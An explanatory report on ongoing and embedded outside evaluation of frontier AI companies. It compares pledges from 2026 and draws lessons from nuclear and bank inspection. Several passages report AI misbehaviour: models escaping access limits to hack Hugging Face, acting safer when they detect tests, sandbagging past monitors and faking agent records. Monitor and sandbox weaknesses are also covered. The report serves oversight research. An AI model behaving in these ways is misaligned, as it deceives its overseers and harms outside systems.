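# Long-Term Evaluation of AI Systems by Independent Institutions

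## Why a single test before release goes out of date

Independent evaluation of AI systems is evaluation by people who neither build nor buy them. An evaluation is a structured test or examination of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Evaluators worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that it might act against the instructions of the company running it.

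Outside evaluators have mostly examined models one at a time, and only once, shortly before release. Since early 2026 a few have tried longer or closer examinations, and in September 2026 the heads of two leading developers promised to give outsiders access on roughly the same terms as their own staff.

### What a pre-release test looks like

When training is nearly complete, the developer saves a version of the model, known as a checkpoint, and gives an outside evaluator access to it, usually through an application programming interface (API). The evaluator's software sends in a task and gets back the model's answer. A biosecurity group might ask for help with a laboratory procedure, while a group interested in autonomy might set a long programming job and see how far the model gets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement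 as the typical form of third-party evaluation to date. Some evaluators have also received variants without the usual refusals, so that they could see how the model responds to requests it would normally refuse.

Some evaluators have had no access to a model before its release, some have had less than a week, and some have had more than twenty working days. Extra time lets evaluators write tests for that particular model and rerun the ones that broke. The public may see only a paragraph about the evaluation in the document that the developer publishes alongside the model.

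Developers have largely decided for themselves whether any outsider tests their systems. In the policies quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

A pre-release test still has value. If an evaluator gets a model to do something dangerous, that version can do it, and the finding stays true. Reassuring results go out of date, because they show only that certain people, using one set of tools for a certain number of days, could not get one version to do something.

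### Why reassuring results do not last

The product keeps changing after the test. A developer may connect the model to web search or other software, let it take in longer documents, train it further for a specialised field, or allow customers to do that training themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats such changes as reasons to test again, and favours testing at intervals throughout a system's life. Its list also includes developments that don't involve the developer. For example, someone outside the company may publish a better way of turning a model into an agent (a program that takes many steps towards a goal by itself). The unchanged model can then do more than it could when it was evaluated.

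Tests also become less informative over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into the data developers use to train their models, so a high score may partly reflect memory. They warn that if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, even yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

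Some dangers arise before a model is released. Developers use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and this use can cause harm without any customer being involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around their limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An outside examination in the weeks before a launch comes too late for an event like that, and a model that is never sold may not get one.

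Testing a model also leaves out the company around it. Suppose two developers run identical models. One has software that monitors its internal agents, and staff who follow up every alarm within the hour. The other sends its alarms to an inbox that nobody reads. An evaluator using an API would get the same answers from both. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether monitoring covers the actions that matter, whether somebody reviews the alarms, and whether agents can get around their restrictions. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on what safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold a model back when something looks wrong. That willingness is hard to measure from outside, and no set of test questions for the model would reveal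 it. For example, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, warns that a model that has this ability and can deceive could look benign to evaluators and act differently once in use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and at 20.6% in some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning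 (training by reward for success). Models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader required.

Those percentages come from different models and are a year old, so they are weak evidence of current levels. The more telling result comes from an experiment in which covert harmful behaviour went up when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and went down when they added it. This is what one would expect if some of the good behaviour in tests exists because of the test, although the summary of Hobbhahn's findings calls it counterintuitive. Repeating the test would not solve this, since a model that recognises it in March will presumably recognise it in June. Apollo Research proposes deeper access for outsiders, including to the model's internals. Records of what models did during ordinary work would help for the same reason.

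### Longitudinal, continuous, embedded

An evaluation arrangement can have any one of three separate properties without the other two. People who want something better than a one-off test often overlook this and ask for "ongoing" or "embedded" evaluation as if the two words meant the same thing.

An assessment is **longitudinal** if it measures the same thing repeatedly and in a way that makes results from different dates comparable. One indicator that Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking is the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete by itself. An evaluator can track the trend by measuring each new model through ordinary customer access, without working inside the company or doing anything between releases.

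In continuous evaluation, testing never stops. Sarma and colleagues mention benchmarks whose maintainers, all outside the developer, replace the questions every month so that models cannot have memorised them. But unless the maintainers match the difficulty of the questions from month to month, a five-point rise between September and October may not mean that models have improved.

**Embedded** assessment is work by outsiders inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues say this access should match that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers (the staff who study whether models do what their developers intend). They expect most of the work to happen in the company's offices, although the kind of access a remote employee has could qualify. In the early cases, the outsiders stayed only briefly. In March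 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

The distinction matters because the properties solve different problems. Comparable measurements over time help evaluators track a product that keeps changing. But to find out whether alarms are going unread, someone has to be on site, or at least have access to the company's records. A resident team could stay for years without producing a trend if it looked at something new each quarter.

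The properties can also conflict, because comparing results over time requires a fixed test, and fixed tests saturate and leak. Sarma and colleagues suggest holding some test questions back under strict access controls, which helps prevent leaks but doesn't help when a test has become too easy.

### Who does the evaluating

Developers' own teams know the most about a model because they built it and saw its failures during training. They can also start evaluating it long before outsiders get access. Their obvious weakness is that they work for the people who want to release the product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, says that outside assessments complement internal ones, rather than replace them, by adding independence of method, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. The Forum represents the companies being examined, but its description is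 hard to fault.

Non-profits have done much of the best-known outside work on frontier models. METR focuses on autonomous agents, and SecureBio on biological risks. Apollo Research argues for such specialist bodies on practical grounds. Detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, takes skills that do not help a developer sell anything, so one outside group can build those skills and spread the effort across several companies. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders do, and that the arrangement is economically viable only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

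Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting company Accenture among its evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio. The startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under assessment.

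Governments have their own institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. They can bring classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that no company has. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the American centre evaluate new systems before release. The agreement covers successive models, but officials still get an early look at each one before the public has it.

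### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the industry slow down, laying out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The second and third need cooperation between companies and between governments. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" at once to the first, which is to give a team of embedded third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control.

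In the terms above, this is a promise of continuous and embedded evaluation. Its wording does not require comparable measurements over time. Amodei made the promise to the public, and Anthropic could withdraw it, which it could not do with a requirement set by a statute or licence. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which suggests that promises alone are not enough.

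By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to act on it by giving METR employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under the new terms, opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The phrase "without editorial control" therefore did not rule out redactions, though METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely.

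OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge by promising outside researchers "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates this promise to 12 September as well. Charnock and colleagues credit only Amodei with committing to an ongoing arrangement, and Altman's pledge was no more enforceable than Amodei's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilot work with four outside organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners, but argues that the pilot falls short of what Altman said. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different, weaker text.

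That text was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump posted online on 29 September. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. It runs to one page. Deutscher summarises its four recommendations:

- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment with safety requirements, and block cyberattacks
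- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that the controls work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they find

The board committee is a real addition because it gives auditors a body to report their findings to. The Accord appears to require much less access than either chief executive had offered. Neither Deutscher nor Basu mentions employee-like access, a minimum length of stay or a right to publish among the Accord's terms, and a company could plausibly satisfy the auditing clause with a short annual visit.

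The Accord creates no enforceable rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes its reference to future "laws or regulations" as vague. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of the evaluators who would have to do the work, set out the minimum terms on which embedded assessment would be credible.

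## What must be settled before outside evaluators work inside a company

A promise of employee-like access does not settle how long the outside evaluators stay, what they may publish, or who must respond when they find something wrong. Charnock and colleagues, whose paper came out nine days after the September promises, sort these matters into seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to answer before the work begins. For most of the questions, the option that gives the public more assurance also places a greater burden on the developer. Developers host embedded evaluators voluntarily, so they may refuse if asked for too much.

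### What to examine, and how to find out

Charnock and colleagues focus on developers' internal use of AI and name three areas as a minimum: monitoring of a company's own AI agents, restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of its models.

Monitoring is the easiest place for outside evaluators to start, because METR has already tried much of this work at Anthropic. Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that read records of what agents do and flag suspicious actions. Running the best monitor on everything would cost too much, so developers run cheap ones widely and save the strong ones for riskier work. An evaluator can check whether risky work gets only a cheap monitor or none, and whether an agent can hide what it is doing. It can also check how flags are handled, since monitors do much of their reading after the agent has acted, and a later filter may discard a flag before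 any person sees it. But companies change their monitoring all the time, so the findings soon go out of date.

Restrictions on AI agents matter when monitoring fails. Sandboxes (closed computing environments) keep agents away from other systems, and permissions decide which tools and data they can use. Evaluators could tell a capable model to break out of a real sandbox and measure how long staff take to notice. Charnock and colleagues know of no such trial so far. To run one, the company would have to show outside evaluators the details that an intruder would want.

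Alignment takes the most expertise to evaluate. A bad tendency may grow during training and then become hard to detect because the model stops putting it into words. Evaluators would therefore examine checkpoints from the middle of training, as Apollo Research had already proposed, and test a sample of the training tasks to see whether a model can earn rewards by cheating. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic checkpoint nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". It was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet the company's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment. Training tasks are secret, but they are valuable mainly in bulk, so a sample reveals fairly little.

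Three areas are a manageable start, but a team allowed to examine only those will probably miss problems in others. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and compliance with any future agreement to slow development.

Evaluators can gather information through access to systems, staff and documents. Testing the systems directly shows how safeguards behave in practice, but an attack on a live monitor can set off real alarms. The developer could label the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out those alarms. This protects daily work, but nobody then learns how staff would respond to a real attack.

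Staff know things that nobody has written down, but they may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Documents let evaluators check a reported success rate against the underlying tests, though the company's lawyers may have to read everything first. Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three kinds of access, so that evaluators can check one against another. A developer should grant requests for relevant information by default and give its reasons when it refuses.

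### How long to stay, and when to come

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan, but it ends on the agreed day even if the evaluators have just found something odd, unless the company extends it. OpenAI did so when METR and Redwood Research needed six days rather than two. A flexible visit lasts until the evaluators have completed certain tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. That suits an unfamiliar system, but neither side can budget for it, and they may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Setting a maximum length would limit the cost.

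Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, like that done by resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants. A team that stays only has to learn the company's systems once, sees changes as they happen, and can test whether earlier fixes still work. But this arrangement occupies scarce evaluators, who may also go easier on company staff after sharing an office with them for a year. The proposed remedy is to have colleagues outside the company periodically review the team's findings. This helps correct lenient conclusions, but the reviewers will struggle to notice questions the resident team never asked.

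Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, someone has to decide when evaluators visit:

- **Ad hoc** visits are the easiest to arrange. The company can choose a moment when it expects good results.
- **Periodic** visits allow comparisons over time, but the company knows when to tidy up.
- **Event-based** visits follow a trigger such as a jump in capability, new permissions for agents or a failed safeguard. Often only the company can see the trigger, so evaluators depend on it to report one.
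- **Unannounced** visits are the likeliest to show ordinary conditions. They are hard to organise when each visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and supervision.

Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic visits, plus visits triggered by specific events, as a stopgap. Their case for continuous assessment is convincing where systems change every week. A resident team could also carry out surprise checks with little extra effort, because its members would already have their laptops and clearances.

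### Terms, publication and escalation

The contract has to cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and some of these conflict. Strict security makes a company more willing to open its systems, but if the company also controls the evaluators' notes, it can influence what they can later prove. Rotating staff prevents evaluators from growing too close to the company, but loses the knowledge that made a long stay worthwhile. A waiting period before evaluators may take a job at the company removes one reason to judge it leniently, but makes recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people. Charnock and colleagues think a ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. For example, Apollo Research keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off any evaluation of it.

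One suggested legal protection is a safe harbour, a promise in the contract that the developer will not sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. That scope is hard to define, and an evaluator who follows an unexpected lead may step outside it when they most need the protection.

What is published can range from nothing to a detailed report. A bare statement that a review took place protects the company's secrets, but readers may assume the evaluators found no problems. A summary gives the evaluators' conclusions, the access they had and the limitations of their work, but not the evidence needed to check them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. SB 53, a California law, also uses three months as the default interval for developers to summarise their internal-use risk assessments for the state. Under the researchers' proposal, the developer could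 redact sensitive material but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that the review happened. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but only findings that companies found acceptable would be published, so readers comparing developers would see a biased sample. They ultimately reject the clause and call for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

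Outside evaluators and the company need to agree on an escalation route, by which a serious finding reaches someone who can act on it. Without one, a response depends on goodwill, and the record is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reports that 154 of 179 significant findings from outside evaluations had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record, though some companies may have acted without saying so.

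Charnock and colleagues want one named senior employee to be responsible for the company's response to the evaluators, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish the recommendations it accepts, a timetable, and its reasons for declining any others. The board matters because a safety executive may lack the power to delay a product, but a board can also be too close to management. Although government has powers that neither has, having evaluators report to it might discourage companies from taking part, so Charnock and colleagues leave this for a later stage. They don't say how serious a finding must be before it goes to the board, and a company and its evaluators are likely to argue about that.

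### What developers stand to lose

Trade secrets are the obvious worry, because an evaluator in the building overhears conversations, sees screens, and learns things from employees that have nothing to do with the assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed devices, access limited to what the task requires, logs of what evaluators open, and desks away from unrelated teams. Evaluators would also have to wait before joining a competitor.

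These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, because evaluators will remember what they learn. Employees have the same knowledge, though, and can often move directly to a rival, so a company that trusts several thousand of them has a weak case against admitting six evaluators. Charnock and colleagues add that working on site is safer than giving outsiders the same access over the internet, where someone might steal their credentials. That argument is persuasive when the level of access is the same, but embedded evaluators would see far more than API testers do, so a company's total exposure could still increase.

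Legal exposure is harder to deal with. If evaluators discover that a monitoring system failed after the company publicly vouched for it, their notes could end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand and seek confidential treatment, but it can't stop a judge from ordering disclosure. Charnock and colleagues admit that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since finding improprieties is part of the purpose of outside evaluation. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, companies that refuse can avoid this risk and keep their problems private. A better contract can't fix that imbalance, but a law requiring every developer to host evaluators could.

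The third objection is that company staff would have to spend time vetting the evaluators, setting up their accounts and answering their questions. Standard contracts and a single company liaison would help, and much of the work is similar to onboarding any new employee. The burden is heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do these evaluations, and a person who spends months at one developer is not testing another's models during that time. Smaller teams and shorter visits would save both sides time but would make the review less thorough.

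### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September as an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make payment depend on what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
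2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board promptly and without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
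4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and evaluators can count on funding even after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, two of the paper's eight authors, also signed the letter, so the letter's broad agreement with the paper is not independent confirmation. Several signatories also work for organisations that do evaluations and have an interest in good terms for evaluators, though that doesn't make the terms wrong.

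The letter is firmer than the paper in places. Its direct line to the board does not depend on a safety executive failing first, and its publication rule allows no exit clause. Only the letter includes a request that funding continue after a hostile finding, though it doesn't specify who would provide the money.

None of the five conditions sets a length of stay or obliges the company to respond to what evaluators find, so a developer could meet them all with a two-week visit and then ignore the report. The exception for intellectual property could also let a company withhold a great deal, since the way it trains its models is both a trade secret and the main evidence about their alignment. How much the exception covers depends largely on the word "critical", which the letter does not define.

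The signatories say their list is incomplete and want such conditions standardised and enforced. They cite AEF-1, a standard that defines a set of terms for evaluations, as an example. AEF-1 was in use before the September promises, and the letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 among its early uses, along with work by SecureBio and Transluce, another evaluator. The signatories add that embedded evaluation will need far more work than this to be effective.

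### Checking claims or gathering evidence

Evaluators who have agreed good terms with a company still have to choose what to test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem in its title. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), helps explain why access and evidence differ. It recommends asking what exactly someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what shows that the test supports the claim.

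Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch harmful behaviour by its agents. Evaluators with full access run several hundred simple attacks, and the monitors catch nearly all of them. This is decent evidence that the monitors catch simple attacks, but little evidence that they would catch an agent that has worked out what they look for. Evaluators can therefore have full access and still run the wrong test. Being on site doesn't guarantee the right access either. METR and Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

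In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators' task is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. The next day's post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), gives four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors:

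1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors or people would detect subversive reasoning.

This gives evaluators a definite job. They can test the same four claims for every new model, which makes results easier to compare over time, and if a developer cannot support one of the claims, the problem is obvious. A company will also find it much harder to overwhelm evaluators with documents when they know which claim they are trying to disprove.

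As with pre-release tests, however, bad results are more conclusive than good ones. One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but clean records can't prove it, because evaluators see only the records that exist. Charnock and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and techniques for faking the record of an agent's actions affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, which is also in doubt. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that escaped monitors built to catch that behaviour.

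The second claim depends on the word "strong". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add that developers, as well as their models, learn what evaluators look for. A short public list of claims would give developers a clear target, so evaluators would at least need to keep how they check those claims unpredictable.

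Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, had questioned the whole approach a few days before Apollo Research set out its design. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' claims about this are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants evaluators to work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

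She expects three benefits from publication. Competitors could learn which safety practices work, in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could join the debate about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra's complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, since some claims are precise. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations from which the Hugging Face attack came, so an evaluator might have confirmed the percentage and missed the danger. This example supports Cotra's case more than a vague claim would, because it shows that evaluators can check a precise number and still be looking in the wrong place.

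The weak point in Cotra's proposal is that the developer usually controls the evidence. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access partly as a substitute. The public then has to trust the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra hopes to avoid. She accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out perfect transparency, and notes that the Hugging Face report itself left out the investigators' prompts and code. A company also can't decide when to stop from evidence alone. Cotra wants companies to eventually use shared standards for this, but developers are already making decisions about their next models.

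The two approaches are more similar in practice than they sound. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes its work at OpenAI, turns the four claims into four open questions, such as whether training encourages subversion. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a useful addition, which is to require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, for instance that a test task resembles the real danger. They think many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified well. Until they can be, "verified" is too strong a word for an evaluator's report. Evaluators would be more accurate if they reported where they looked, how hard they tried to prove the company wrong, and which records they never saw.

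## What resident inspection of banks and nuclear plants shows

When Amodei promised to host outside evaluators, he pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. US nuclear plants have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Both systems embed inspectors on site for continuous oversight and are old enough to have a record of failures as well as successes.

### A resident inspector's work at a nuclear plant

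The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US nuclear plants, once sent inspectors out from five regional offices, and they spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early review by Congress's auditors. In June 1974 the agency's predecessor began a trial that based inspectors at or near the plants, and the NRC adopted the scheme in 1977. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* that the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the scheme's expansion. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

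An NRC regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires nuclear plants to give resident inspectors an office with "visual and acoustic privacy". Once inspectors have shown identification and complied with the security and radiation rules, they get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The NRC added the comparison with employees because commenters on the draft asked for it. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC supplies its own furniture and communication equipment. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators work on devices managed by the developer.

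Each site has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and come in on some nights and weekends. Specialists from the regional offices cover subjects such as security, emergency planning and radiation protection. Some inspections recur only every three or four years. The NRC's inspection manual requires a four-yearly inspection once in each fixed block of four annual cycles, so two could fall about seven years apart. Plants also report figures such as their number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC combines these with the inspectors' findings to assess seven areas of safety, and posts the results for each plant online.

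Suppose a resident finds that poor maintenance has left an emergency generator unable to start. If the problem is more than minor, NRC analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and give the finding a colour:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant fixes the problem, and inspectors check a sample of such fixes |
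| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, which also examines how the plant is run |

Problems in some areas, such as emergency planning, can't be expressed as a chance of core damage, so the NRC grades those findings with decision charts. The operator can dispute any grade above green before it becomes final. Inspectors report their findings to the plant's management, and the agency sends experts back if necessary to check that management has dealt with them. Several white findings in one area can bring the same response as a yellow one. In the worst case, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

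The NRC could set these thresholds in advance because engineers had a reasonably well-accepted way to estimate the danger. Charnock and colleagues did not set thresholds in advance for AI.

### Examiners at a large bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banking groups, as Bennett notes in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*.

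Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, an examiner may investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Much of the work is routine. The Federal Reserve's teams plan their examinations in an annual cycle and spend most of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet people at every level of the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask how they reached particular decisions. They mainly assess whether the bank manages its risks properly. They check the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is incomplete.

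An examiner who finds a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for the bank to fix it. Examiners have also long graded banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements. The demands and grades are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. Confidentiality makes managers more willing to talk and avoids frightening depositors, but outsiders can't tell whether examiners are doing their job until a bank gets into trouble.

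If a bank does not comply, its supervisor can issue formal orders. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of law at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that supervisors can make a large bank stop a line of business, limit its growth, change its management or, in extreme cases, close. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed her remarks in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) splits bank supervision between two teams. A standing team supervises each large euro-area bank throughout the year. A separate team inspects the bank on site for a fixed period, with the scope, timetable and staff decided in advance. Charnock and colleagues note that the bank must give these inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The inspectors write their report and leave, and the standing team follows up. The inspectors know the bank less well than a resident inspector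 would, but they have less reason to defend earlier judgements about it.

### Evidence that supervision works, and two failures

The effect of resident inspectors at nuclear plants is hard to measure because within a few years every plant had them, which left no comparison group. Economists have had more evidence from banking, where the amount and strictness of supervision vary.

The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank with bigger neighbours in its district may get less attention than a bank of the same size elsewhere. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) matched such banks and found that the more closely supervised ones had less risky loans and less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

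*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared federal and state examiners who take turns at the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and differences between the banks can't explain the gap. A rating therefore depends partly on who gives it, even in an industry with a century of practice and a common grading scale.

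Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises two more studies. In one, supervisors usually identified troubled banks before they failed, and examinations made banks recognise losses sooner. Stricter supervision led to more and faster closures, which saved the deposit insurer money but reduced lending. The other study found that examiners' ratings largely reflect public data but add information the public doesn't have. On-site examinations and physical proximity made the ratings more informative.

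The finding on proximity is the most relevant to embedded evaluation, but none of these studies isolates the effect of stationing inspectors on site permanently. Frequent visits by a well-informed team might achieve much the same results.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 while under regular supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Signature Bank and First Republic failed the same spring. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks the three as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's review of Signature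 partly blamed a shortage of examiners, a worrying precedent for AI evaluation, which also has few qualified people.

Examiners formally criticised Silicon Valley Bank's modelling of interest-rate risk in November 2022, but the bank collapsed four months later, and supervisors had been slow to use their power to intervene. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post opposing bank-style supervision of AI, argues that examiners missed an elementary mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending, which is too simple an account of this case. The bank was also too small to be among the eight groups with the largest Federal Reserve teams, so its collapse is weaker evidence about those teams than about supervision in general.

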